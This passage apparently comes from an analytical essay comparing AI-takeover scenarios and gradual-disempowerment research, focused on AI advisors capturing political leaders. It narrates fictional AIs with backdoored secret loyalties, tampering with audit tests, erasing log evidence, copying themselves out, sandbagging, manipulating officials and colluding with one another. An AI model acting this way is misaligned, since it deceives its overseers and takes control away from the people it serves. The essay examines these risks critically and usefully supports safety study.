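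In the slowdown ending, nobody tries it. Some members have scruples, and others worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The AIs' readable reasoning also makes a secret loyalty much harder to hide. If their reasoning weren't readable, the outcome would depend a lot on the character of perhaps a dozen people.

### A chief executive takes over

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (AI Futures Project, October 2025) removes most of these obstacles. It borrows the companies and dates of *AI 2027* but assumes that developers can give AIs the aims they choose. It also assumes that nobody can reliably check what those aims are, that one company is well ahead of all others, and that its chief executive is power-hungry.

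The team's estimates of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming no AI takeover, range from 2% to 20%. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at 50% would halve these figures, to between 1% and 10%. The estimates cover every way a chief executive might do it, and would be higher if they included small groups. Kastner, introducing a repost of the scenario, calls it one plausible story among a few that seem about equally likely to him, so this particular story must be a good deal less likely than these estimates.

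In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to panic about AI and perhaps nationalise his company. He wants a good future for humanity, and he also wants to stay in charge. He doesn't know how to corrupt an AI's training, and he doesn't dare ask his engineers. But he already discusses company policy with Agent-3, and he has access to a version that never refuses a request and keeps no record. It tells him that a team of its copies could corrupt the training if someone disabled some of the monitoring and gave them access to certain databases. He becomes more convinced as he discusses the plan with it.

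In August he gives the order. OpenBrain has recently discovered Chinese spies, so he pretends to be investigating insiders and persuades a few submissive employees in security and alignment to give him the access he still lacks. The copies of Agent-3 then retrain OpenBrain's AIs on doctored data. Once deployed, Agent-4 appears to follow the written rules but actually serves him.

The government creates the Oversight Committee later that year and takes away his special access, but by then it is too late. Several members consider seizing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Its successor, Agent-5, inherits the loyalty. Early in 2028, Agent-5 and the Committee persuade the government to merge the rival AI projects into OpenBrain. The heads of the other companies distrust the chief executive and insist on having their own AIs audit Agent-5. Agent-5 recognises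 the tests, tampers with the testing equipment and passes. Officials blame envy for the complaints that follow, and they are partly right.

By late 2028, anyone ambitious takes advice from Agent-5. It writes speeches for everyone, but better ones for the chief executive and his allies. It also subtly sabotages his rivals at crucial moments and promotes favourable stories about him on social media. A politician close to him wins the presidency and makes him a special advisor, and he gradually replaces the other presidential advisors with his own people. Eventually he resembles a Japanese shogun, with the President as his powerless emperor. China's diplomats negotiate with him first, and then the two presidents meet to shake hands. Agent-5 has built hidden weaknesses into the Pentagon's autonomous weapons, but he never has to use them.

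The Committee's rules in the slowdown ending would not have stopped this chief executive, because he corrupts the AIs before the Committee exists. Its members could read every log and find only Agent-4's sensible warnings against rash schemes. They would need to scrap Agent-4 and start again with AIs whose reasoning people can read, as OpenBrain does in that ending.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubts that subtle manipulation could multiply the chief executive's odds of becoming dictator by more than ten. If those odds started at 1 to 1,000, they would still be only 1 to 100. The commenter has low confidence in this estimate and accepts that a loyal Agent-5 could cause trouble in many other ways. But it is a fair objection to the late 2028 part of the story, which needs everything to go the chief executive's way. Social media and good speeches influence elections, but a politician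 with both can easily lose. The chief executive could also use the weapons to take power, although a coup would be much less quiet.

It is also unclear whether anyone could instil such a loyalty. Forethought points out that researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", AIs that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that in technical work a "backdoor" often means something narrower than a secret loyalty, namely a hidden behaviour that appears in response to a trigger. An advisor loyal to the chief executive would have to work out, in situations nobody foresaw, which advice to a senator would serve the chief executive. The experiments make it plausible that an AI could hide a loyalty like this, but they are much weaker evidence that a trainer could reliably produce one.

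The AI Futures Project sees a tension between the scenario's two main technical assumptions. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how developers could be sure of giving it the right ones. The chief executive can't inspect Agent-5's goals either, and a loyal Agent-5 would look "basically identical from the outside" to one that was using him and would later turn on him. The AI Futures Project hopes this might deter people like him. It might deter a cautious executive, but this one made up his mind in long private conversations with the AI that was going to carry out the plan, so he may be the first leader it captures.

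A competent government could prevent this kind of takeover, and the AI Futures Project thinks doing so would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. It recommends letting the government and the public see early on what happens inside AI companies, and overseeing every employee, including the chief executive, with systems that none of them can tamper with. It also recommends that companies make all their powerful AIs follow the written rules, so that no internal version will do whatever it is asked. The claim seems right for August 2027, when the chief executive has to ask people for access and switch off monitors, which ordinary security can detect. It no longer holds in early 2028, when even hostile experts with their own AIs find nothing.

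Oversight of employees would also miss a loyalty that was only partly secret. The AI Futures Project mentions that a chief executive could edit the long, vague rules so that conflicts between them resolve in his favour, and publish a summary that leaves this out. People who noticed might be loyal to him or feel unable to object. A president could do something similar.

### AI advice in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation written as a scenario. In it, the US and China agree to slow down and monitor each other's AI chips, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, reports that the team behind the plan gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

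Advice to leaders is a small but important part of Plan A. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that voters, politicians and the media would consult a range of AI advisors descended from today's forecasting tools. The hope is that trustworthy AIs could convince people that good policies will work and that the alternatives will end badly. Alexander calls this the team's "excuse" for expecting such good decisions from American politics. Agent-5 also convinces politicians that its policies will go well, so the plan needs a way for them to tell trustworthy advisors from ones like Agent-5.

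Its answer is openness and competition. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". On the 80,000 Hours podcast he argued that people deserve to know exactly what values a company puts into its AIs, and compared this to the list of ingredients on food. Customers' conversations would stay private. Companies would publish their research and progress would be slower, so others could catch up and politicians could choose among several equally good advisors. This should make a secret loyalty much harder to create, and a politician could notice poisoned advice by asking a competitor's AI. Comparing their advice would help less if the AIs shared a fault, which is quite possible when companies can copy each other's training methods.

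Around 2040, the plan also has governments hand some of their power to AIs. Unlike capture, this handover would be formal and deliberate. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, the AIs get the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and could refuse a leader who ordered a launch during a coup. Humans keep control of ordinary policy, but it is harder to say how much of it leaders would still decide themselves after years of consulting AI forecasters that are usually right.

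## Rival AIs, other authors and how the stories compare

Plan A depends on politicians comparing advice from several AIs. Leaders can also do this in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, an earlier AI Futures Project scenario from early 2026, but it doesn't save most of them. Three AIs compete in the story. Agent-4 still belongs to OpenBrain and still has its own aims. Its Chinese counterpart, first called Deep-1 and later Deep-2, also has its own aims. Elara-3, from the American company Elaris Labs, is honest and mostly has the aims its developers intended.

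### Agent-4 writes to the world's leaders

In October 2027, after the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Over a week they run hundreds of tests, some of which no human team could have designed. Elara-3 becomes confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

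Chinese researchers ask Deep-1 to help them interpret the published results. Deep-1 has secretly allied itself with a stolen copy of Agent-4, and it nudges them towards doubt. Most of them remain uncertain but suspect that Agent-4 is, if anything, better aligned than Elara-3, and that Washington shut it down because it would not serve American ambitions. China's leaders find this easy to believe. They still freeze their copies of Agent-4 in case it sabotages them, but they continue to trust Deep-1, which led them to this interpretation.

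Before the freeze takes full effect, Agent-4 copies itself to cryptocurrency farms and regional cloud providers. It has seen how much influence Deep-2 has within the Chinese Communist Party and wants the same in other countries. On 5 November it leaks its weights online, so that any government with enough computing power can run it, and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries.

Agent-4 tells foreign leaders that the US shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It concedes that they have good reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust Washington even less. It warns that the US will have superintelligence within a year and can then turn every other country into a client state. It promises that a government that hosts it will get the technology to hold its own and to press the US to stop. It says the host can watch everything it does and switch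 it off if it ever stops acting in the national interest. It also warns that governments that decline will fall behind those that accept. Agent-4 tells leaders who seem open to temptation that it could also help them personally and politically.

The concession is the cleverest part of the message because a leader who doubts Agent-4's honesty can still believe that depending on it is less dangerous than depending on the US. American test results can't easily change his mind, since they come from a government he already distrusts.

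The off switch is also less useful than it sounds. A president can turn off the copies in his own datacentres, but others will keep running elsewhere, some of them for criminals. Agent-4 has learned to protect its goals from retraining, and it can quietly underperform at any task that would work against them. The president would have to notice that Agent-4's advice had begun to work against his country while relying on Agent-4 for more and more of his information.

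Washington threatens any government that runs Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also offers countries that let American auditors inspect their large datacentres access to Elara-3 and a share in a fund of 15% of America's AI computing power. Its closest allies, which get seats on the Oversight Committee and votes on some high-stakes decisions, accept quickly. But the offer would leave other countries dependent on the US, which doesn't promise them access to later models. For reasons that have little to do with how trustworthy Elara-3 is, more than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and cautiously start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

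### From police work to weapons

Agent-4 then creates the problems it offers to solve. It secretly helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals, while governments that use it for policing and cyberdefence see crime fall sharply. An official who checked the figures would find that they were real. If someone traces a crime to Agent-4, it claims that criminals bypassed its safeguards, which is plausible because anyone can download it.

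Agent-4 and Deep-2 use tens of thousands of disguised online accounts to spread hostility towards the US. Some governments threaten to bomb American datacentres, and others use Agent-4 to launch cyberattacks on American AI projects. As war looks more likely, many governments let Agent-4 choose targets for drone swarms and cruise missiles. Where leaders refuse, Agent-4 hacks whatever military software it can reach, so refusing only partly protects them. Neither AI manages to get into any country's nuclear command system.

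All this happens within a month of the first message, which is hard to believe because armed forces ordinarily take years to adopt a new weapon. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs. He also thinks the US might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed.

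A reader of the scenario objects that real governments would do much less. In the story, a faulty AI update to hospital software kills four intensive-care patients in the first half of 2027, and public anger makes officials more willing to act on the leaked memo. The reader expects such deaths to make headlines for only a day, and thinks an honest AI would have to be far more persuasive to make those in power care. If so, the President might never order the tests, and Agent-4 could stay at OpenBrain without seeking support abroad.

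### What influence over leaders buys

Despite this influence, the two misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. They can't improve the odds by waiting, because the US has more computing power and will soon make Elara-3 far more capable than they are.

On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that they might respond to further AI progress with nuclear weapons. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a big enough war, so they offer Elara-3 a settlement. Deep-2 will get half the resources in space, Agent-4 will get a quarter, and Elara-3 will manage the remaining quarter for the US and its allies. Elara-3 can also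 do as it sees fit with Earth. A new AI, Consensus-1, will enforce this bargain and a public arms control treaty.

According to a note in the scenario, Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese Communist Party, which is much stronger than any government hosting Agent-4. Agent-4 had planned for a possible deal from the start, since influence over governments would help it whether it negotiated or tried to seize power. The leaders who trusted Agent-4 get very little. They hear about the treaty but not about the division of space, and the authoritarian ones later lose power to a US-led world government.

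The ending is weak evidence that captured leaders would give an AI only bargaining power. The scenario's main author considers this ending about as hard to predict as the alternative, in which the deal collapses and the AIs attempt a takeover during a world war. He let the deal hold largely because that was easier to model.

Elara-3 also has great influence over American leaders. After the Iranian attack, they are tempted to ignore the threats and carry on. Elara-3 persuades them to seek a deal, explaining that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as human leaders would. It later negotiates a deal with the other two AIs and reports the entire discussion to the White House, which accepts the terms because it sees no alternative.

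The American leaders look close to captured if the test is whether they would have followed the opposite advice. They already wanted to ignore the threats, and would almost certainly have done so if Elara-3 had agreed. They know the real terms of the bargain, unlike the leaders in Beijing, and they could refuse it, but they first hear of it only after the AIs have worked it out.

In 2028 the treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. The economy is in disarray, and some people want to withdraw from the treaty, but the AIs all advise their governments to stay in. A Brazilian minister who doubted Agent-4 and managed to get a second opinion from Elara-3 would hear the same advice and might feel reassured, not knowing that the AIs have a private bargain to protect. Comparing advisors works best when their interests differ, and this bargain has removed most of the difference.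 The advice may still be good for Brazil, since the likely alternative is war.

The main author expects governments that consult Elara-3 to get steadily better at pursuing their own interests, and those that consult the other two to make steadily worse decisions. That should eventually make the bad advisors easier to spot, although Agent-4's hosts see crime fall long before they discover what they have lost.

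### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates. An AI clearly wins over a leader in only one, "Take-off".

In that scenario, a small team at FrontierAI, the leading company, becomes uneasy in late 2027 because its AIs behave too perfectly. The team suspects the AIs have learned what evaluators want to see. Executives dismiss the concern. Researchers who raise questions have their security clearances delayed or receive poor performance reviews, and most stop speaking up. A sophisticated smear campaign targets a whistleblower who goes public.

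By the second half of 2028, tens of thousands of AI agents at FrontierAI work together so closely that staff treat them as one system, Pantheon. It tailors its arguments to each researcher and can convince them of ideas they would normally reject. A sceptical mathematician, for example, might get a proof built around his favourite technique. Senior engineers defer to it, and the chief executive starts asking it for strategic advice, which makes some of his colleagues wonder who is running the company.

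The President is worried about how much power FrontierAI has and, to limit it, asks the chief executive to release Pantheon to the public. The chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him, and the release puts Pantheon into organisations all over the world. By 2030 AIs run entire organisations, and the humans in charge mostly approve their recommendations. A year earlier, people still overruled the AIs, but most have since learned that the AIs are nearly always right. That record is a better reason for trust than the few quiet weeks in *AI 2027*'s race ending, but leaders can learn little from it about what the AIs will do once they no longer need approval.

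The two endings follow from the same events, and the chief executive could not have known from what he saw in 2028 which one was coming. In one, the AIs broadly serve human welfare, and people become healthier and richer but feel that they no longer control much. In the other, most of the AIs have only pretended to share human aims. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours. Their replacements all push to expand robot production rapidly, and the AIs extort the surviving leaders by threatening their families.

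It is odd that the AIs need to kill leaders who nearly always approve their recommendations. Perhaps they expected the leaders to reject the new policy, which sometimes sacrifices large cities. If so, the Centre for Future Generations' scenario limits what trusted advice can achieve. *AI 2027* has no such limit, since Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build where people live.

In "Diplomacy", American trials of an AI for military logistics and targeting support include an internal audit, which finds that the AI consistently recommends strategies that favour its parent company, even against the national interest. The scenario doesn't explain how the bias got there. The auditors are better placed to notice it than a senator reading a single slanted memo, because they can look for a pattern across many recommendations and do so before anyone depends on the system.

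In "Arms race", commanders in wargames stop planning operations and just approve what the AI proposes. When war breaks out over Taiwan in one of the endings, they defer to AIs more and more because human decisions are too slow. The AIs have no hidden aims, and they recommend both escalation and restraint. Heads of state still make some of the biggest decisions themselves, as when China's President gambles on missile strikes against American datacentres when the war is going badly.

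No AI advisor captures a leader in the other two scenarios. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and remains a useful but narrow tool. In "Big AI", a few American companies become so important that in one ending they can threaten to damage Europe's economy by leaving. European leaders know who is pressuring them, and the European Commission refuses to give in.

### Laine's trusted AIs and unimpressed officials

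In Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), the public trusts AIs a great deal, but no AI advisor captures a leader by 2029. People find AIs "almost always correct" in everyday use and come to regard them as wise. Some join cults built around AI characters and agree to constant surveillance because the AI recommends it. Typically, the human who created the character poses as its assistant and collects the money and status. When asked whether people would notice political bias in the AIs, Laine replied that they sometimes would, but would still find AIs the most trustworthy source available, much as they do with Wikipedia.

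Governments are harder to impress. In late 2027, the leaders of Anthropic (which appears under its real name) tell President Trump and other senior officials that their newest model is as generally capable as a human. The officials don't see what is new about it, partly because OpenAI and Google have been telling them something different. China's leadership uses AI advice to strengthen its hold on the party by requiring most members to attend weekly sessions with an AI tutor in Xi Jinping Thought. Xi overestimates China's military AI because the people around him tell him what he wants to hear.

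Laine also gives a reason why persuasive AIs might not gain much political influence. By 2025, the AIs in the story are as persuasive as humans in controlled text conversations. But real persuasion often depends on building relationships with the right people over a long time, and the AIs are poor at long-term planning. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is good at it, so the two stories differ mainly in when AIs learn to plan. In the early 2030s of Laine's story, governments are "still piloted by humans who make real strategy decisions", but they rely on enormous amounts of AI work and delegate more each year.

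In the discussion below the scenario, a commenter predicted that AI companies would supplant the American government. Laine answered that politicians are pretty good at recognising serious threats to their power, and that several companies would face a single government. The commenter thought politicians would react too slowly. Laine's argument is convincing for companies that openly compete with the state, but less convincing for an advisor that helps each politician win elections and pass laws, because they have little reason to see it as a threat.

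### Dictators and democracies

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI could capture a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. Where one person holds most of the power, the AI has to win over only that person. In a democracy it also has to deal with courts, a legislature, the press and an opposition.

The scenarios give Harari's argument mixed support. In the rival-AIs story, a whistleblower and a newspaper help get Agent-4 shut down in the US, while China's leaders realise too late that their own AI has betrayed them. But Brazil and India accept Agent-4, as do Russia and Iran. In *AI 2027*'s race ending, Agent-5 wins over most of the American government within months by advising hundreds of people at once. Divided power offers less protection when every branch of government consults the same system. Harari's argument is stronger where rival institutions use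 different AIs, or where judges and journalists can work without one.

### How the stories compare

The forecasts differ widely in how quickly AIs gain influence. Agent-4 goes from its first message to choosing military targets in under a month, while Pantheon's users take about two years to stop overruling AIs. The slower version is easier to believe, since people have time to overrule the AI and learn they were wrong.

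Objectors succeed in only a few cases, and always before the leaders depend on the AI. Auditors find the biased military system during its trials, and the worried OpenBrain researchers get Agent-4 shut down in two of the three stories in which they warn about it. But an early warning isn't enough by itself, since the same researchers lose the vote in *AI 2027*'s race ending, and FrontierAI ignores its doubters months before its chief executive turns to Pantheon.

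These stories are not independent evidence, and where they agree, the writers may have learned from each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised on the Centre for Future Generations scenarios. Daan Juijn, one of the Centre's authors, gave feedback on the rival-AIs scenario, and that scenario's main author borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*.

| Scenario and AI | Who takes the advice | Whose aims it serves | How it wins trust | How long it takes | Who objects, and what happens to them |
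|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending: Agent-5 | OpenBrain's executives, the Oversight Committee, then most senior officials | Its own | Excellent advice and false evidence of safety | One to a few months | Researchers lose a 6–4 vote; officials who refuse to use it lose influence |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: Safer-3 and Safer-4 | The President and the head of OpenBrain | Those its developers intended, under the Committee's control | Researchers can read the reasoning of earlier models | Weeks | Some staff beg for more time as the AIs outpace them |
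| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: DeepCent-2 | China's leaders | Its own | Useful advice and false evidence of safety | About six months | American diplomats warn China but can't prove their case |
| *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*: Agent-4 and Agent-5 | The Committee, then almost every ambitious politician | The chief executive's | Good advice and rigged tests | About a year | Rival company heads complain; officials blame envy |
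| AI Futures Project, rival AIs: Agent-4 | The leaders of more than a dozen countries | Its own | Distrust of the US, and success against crime it secretly encourages | Under a month | The US warns and threatens sanctions; the host governments ignore it |
| AI Futures Project, rival AIs: Elara-3 | The White House | Those of the US and its allies | Safety tests and honest reports | Four or five months | Leaders who want to ignore the threats change their minds |
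| Centre for Future Generations, "Take-off": Pantheon and its rivals | A chief executive, then the heads of most organisations | Broadly human aims in one ending, the AIs' own in the other | Arguments fitted to each person, and being nearly always right | About two years | Researchers face demotion or fall silent; a whistleblower suffers a smear campaign |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Diplomacy": a military support system | American military staff, in trials | Its parent company's | It doesn't | Auditors catch it during trials | The auditors expose the bias |
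| Centre for Future Generations, "Arms race": military AIs | Commanders on both sides | No hidden aims | Speed that humans can't match | Under a year | Protesters demand openness, with little effect |
| Laine: several companies' AIs | The public; no leader captured by 2029 | Mostly their users' | Being right and helpful every day | No capture by 2029 | Anthropic briefs officials, who see little new |

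## Gradual disempowerment: leaders who defer with no AI plotting

In the Centre for Future Generations' "Arms race" scenario, commanders defer to AIs that have no hidden aims. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole governments could also come to defer to AIs in peacetime. Officials would ask AIs for more and more help because the help is good, and governments would gradually stop serving the people they govern.

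### What governments need from people

Institutions look after people partly because people vote, sue and protest. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize a less visible reason, that institutions can't run without people. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and clerks to carry out its orders. If it treats them badly enough, they work less, leave the country or disobey. Companies need employees who turn up and customers who can pay. These needs push institutions to serve people even when those in charge care little about them.

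AI could remove a state's need for its citizens' taxes and labor. A state whose economy ran on AIs could tax the companies that owned them, and would lose little revenue if its citizens earned nothing. It could use autonomous weapons against a crowd instead of relying on soldiers who might refuse to fire. Citizens might keep the vote, but the government could ignore them at much less risk to itself. Oil states are a rough precedent, since governments that can fund themselves from oil often tax their citizens lightly and take little notice of them. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Oil states still need people as soldiers and clerks, though, and a state with capable enough AIs might not.

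Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy and culture to drift in the same direction. As wages disappear, people's spending has less influence on what companies produce. AIs also write more of the news and stories, and harmful ideas can last longer. In the past, a society whose beliefs kept its members from working would decline, and so would those beliefs, but AIs could keep such a society running.

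People can normally use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by voting for politicians who will restrain companies. But a state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to restrain them, and voters who get their news from AIs may not ask it to. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that giving each AI the aims its designers intended would not be enough to prevent the drift. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They also warn that it could end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to flourish.

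In this account, elected officials keep their offices but do less and less of the work. Politicians ask AIs which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. AIs also carry out much of the law. In time, governments may see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk and try to reduce their number. A minister might have to ask an AI whether a bill did what she had requested, because the bill would refer to hundreds of other laws that AIs had also drafted.

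This argument explains why a government might stop listening to its citizens better than it explains why a president might stop running the government. A president doesn't hold office because the economy needs his labour, and he has every reason to keep his power. *Why do we need social singularity?* observes that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The part of the argument about citizens depends on that progress, since a state can do without workers only when AIs can do nearly all the work, but a president could come to rely on an AI advisor long before then.

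Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), a forerunner of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, describes one way a leader could lose control. Training makes AIs good at whatever people can measure. For example, a minister may want less crime but be able to measure only reported crime. His AI lowers that figure at first by preventing crimes, and eventually by hiding police failures and discouraging complaints. Because the figures look good, the minister has no reason to interfere. Laws likewise come to look as though they address real problems, while people get worse at noticing those problems.

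The second half of Christiano's essay is about AIs that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to *AI 2027*'s race ending. Even in the first half, the AIs pursue slightly wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if AIs did exactly what a ministry or company wanted, because these institutions don't reliably want what is good for people.

### Why a leader would defer

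Competition could give a president a reason to hand over decisions he would prefer to keep. In an invented example, two rival leaders each choose whether to rely on their own judgement or defer to an AI. The table shows one leader's scores, which cover everything he cares about, including staying in charge. His rival faces the same choice with the same scores.

| | Rival keeps his own judgement | Rival defers |
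|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps his own judgement** | 3 | 1 |
| **Leader defers** | 4 | 2 |

If a leader's rival keeps his own judgement, the leader scores 3 by doing the same and 4 by deferring to his AI, which makes better and faster decisions than the rival can. If the rival defers, the leader scores 1 by keeping his own judgement and 2 by deferring. Deferring gains him a point either way. The same is true for the rival, so both defer and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept their own judgement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both leaders may foresee this outcome, but neither gains by stopping alone.

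The rivals could be two countries, two parties or two ministers fighting over a budget. In *AI 2027*, officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose influence to those who use it. They would probably have lost influence just as fast if Agent-5 had been honest.

In the example, deferring gains a leader only one point, so he is better off using his own judgement if he expects to lose more than that from bad advice. That loss is hard to estimate. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI decision-makers could seem better than people on average and still sometimes make much worse decisions. A leader who has seen a hundred good recommendations and no disaster will tend to underestimate the loss. Some of the damage may also appear only after he has left office.

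Voters could also change the result by taking more than a point from any leader who deferred. But they would have to know about the deference, and a president who signs whatever his AI drafts looks much like one who wrote it himself. If the AI's policies work, voters may reward him, and they seem more likely to punish a visible failure than the habit of deferring.

The leaders could also agree to hold back. Such a promise would be worth little if they met only once, but rival governments deal with each other for years. Suppose each leader keeps his own judgement until the other defers, then defers for good, and values each round at some fraction *d* of the round before it. Keeping the promise is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, or 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is at least as good whenever *d* is 1/2 or more. A leader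 who expects to be in power for another twenty years could easily meet this condition, but one who faces an election in six months might not.

This arithmetic assumes that each leader can tell whether the other has deferred. Inspectors can count AI chips, as they do in Plan A, but they can't easily find out whether a president has thought about the memo he signed. Limits on particular decisions would be easier to check. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that regulators could keep AI from making decisions in some government roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as they require trials of new drugs. They also suggest requiring human oversight of certain high-stakes decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for nuclear launches. Such a law could stop an AI from launching a missile itself, but it wouldn't stop a commander from approving every launch the AI recommended.

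The agreement also depends on the rivals remaining equals. If whoever defers first gets so far ahead that he wins for good, his rivals' threat to defer later won't deter him.

### Advice that is hard to refuse

In the example, a leader who regrets deferring can go back to his own judgement in the next round, but in practice that might become steadily harder.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how dependence on AI could reinforce itself. In this scenario, AIs first write emails and handle paperwork, then run departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage. Once AIs set the pace of business, a company needs more AI to keep up, and managers who insist on deciding for themselves fall behind. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Switching the AIs off would then be as disruptive as switching off the power grid, and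 a government that removed AI from its armed forces would leave them outmatched.

Hendrycks and colleagues write about whole economies and don't show how one official with the authority to refuse would lose the ability to do so. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada come closer in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023). They consider a cautious authority that allows AI only to advise, but they don't think this restriction can last. They argue that as the authority comes to trust and depend on the AI, "there may be no alternative to accepting its advice".

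The argument depends on a difference between two parts of a financial regulator's job. Everyday supervision of banks, such as catching fraud and checking compliance, produces a lot of data, the rules rarely change, and most mistakes are small. AI should do well at this, and repeated success will build trust. Preventing and managing financial crises gives the AI few examples to learn from, because a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43 and each crisis differs from the last. Political leaders may also settle what they want to achieve only once a crisis has started. The AI may still give advice about a crisis as confidently as it does about everyday supervision.

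A central bank governor might have to decide before markets open on Monday whether to rescue a large bank. Her AI has simulated the possible rescues, using a model of the financial system that her staff may not be able to understand. It gives her two options, one that looks sensible and one that looks disastrous. Danielsson and Uthemann note that an AI might frame the choice this way on purpose, to keep her from making what it considers a mistake, and that human advisors do the same. She could refuse both options, but she would have only a few hours to come up with something better.

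She may not be able to get rid of the AI after the crisis either, because by then it performs so many vital functions that turning it off could itself cause a disaster. Exchanges can now halt trading during a sudden crash, but Danielsson and Uthemann think this may not work once AI is running throughout the system.

She could ask another AI, but a few companies may end up supplying both banks and their regulators. If a bank did something harmful on its AI's recommendation, a regulator using the same AI might see nothing wrong. Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to use different systems from the banks they supervise and to ask several suppliers about important questions. They admit that running several systems causes problems when the answers conflict. Somebody then has to decide which answer to believe, which takes judgement the staff may have stopped practising.

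This is a forecast by two economists. When they revised the paper in 2024, they had only anecdotal evidence about how authorities used AI, which was mostly for routine forecasting, basic text analysis and simple data processing. They may also be too pessimistic about the advisory role. A central bank could keep a team that handles simulated crises without AI, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. But the team would be expensive, and after two decades without a crisis, a finance minister looking for savings would be tempted to cut it.

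*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a more general version of the argument, concluding that an AI that can only talk gains control as quickly as its user stops questioning what it tells him. Each answer affects how carefully the user checks later ones, so the harm an answer can do changes with use. A company's tests before release might therefore show that no single answer could do much harm, but miss this change. On this view, an advisor becomes dangerous through long use and doesn't have to be especially intelligent. The bank governor's AI fits this description, since it gains most of its influence during the quiet years.

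As AIs' work and records become harder for people to follow, Bernardi and colleagues expect institutions to use other AIs to audit them. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), an institution gets worse at making judgements each time it bypasses its people, until they still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise and social standing to challenge an AI's decision. A leader in that position would be captured.

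### Whether an honest advisor would prevent it

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, centres its criticism on the point that if the AIs aren't plotting, a leader could ask one of them whether he is losing control. The critic accepts that ordinary citizens could lose most of their influence. When wages disappear, people will still own the companies and the computers, but most of the income will go to a few owners. That would concentrate power in their hands rather than take it away from everyone.

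The critic can't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power. If developers know how to give AIs the aims they intend, these leaders can have truthful, superintelligent assistants, and they will surely want them. The assistants will warn them that their present course leads to catastrophe. The leaders don't need to care about humanity to act, since they want to keep their own power. Because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly, they can probably reach a lasting agreement that gets them out of a prisoner's dilemma, and AI can help them coordinate. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate isn't based on a calculation, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

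An honest advisor could also make leaders better at their jobs. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman gave the example of a government that wants a vaccine quickly. An AI advisor could show what in the system was slowing it down, and explain that replacing a certain person or cancelling a certain regulation would bring the vaccine sooner. Governments make many mistakes that hardly anyone wants, and leaders who fixed them on an AI's advice would get more of what they wanted.

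The critic also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AIs could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Letting them overrule such an AI might be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This objection applies to the invented example, where each leader scores 2 when both defer because shared deference is assumed to be a loss. If both countries got excellent government as a result, the score might be 5. Deferring would still be best for each leader, and nobody would have reason to regret it.

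The critic also argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond. People will understand the problem much better once it has begun, and they will have powerful AIs to help them. A coup or a sudden AI takeover may be over before anyone can react.

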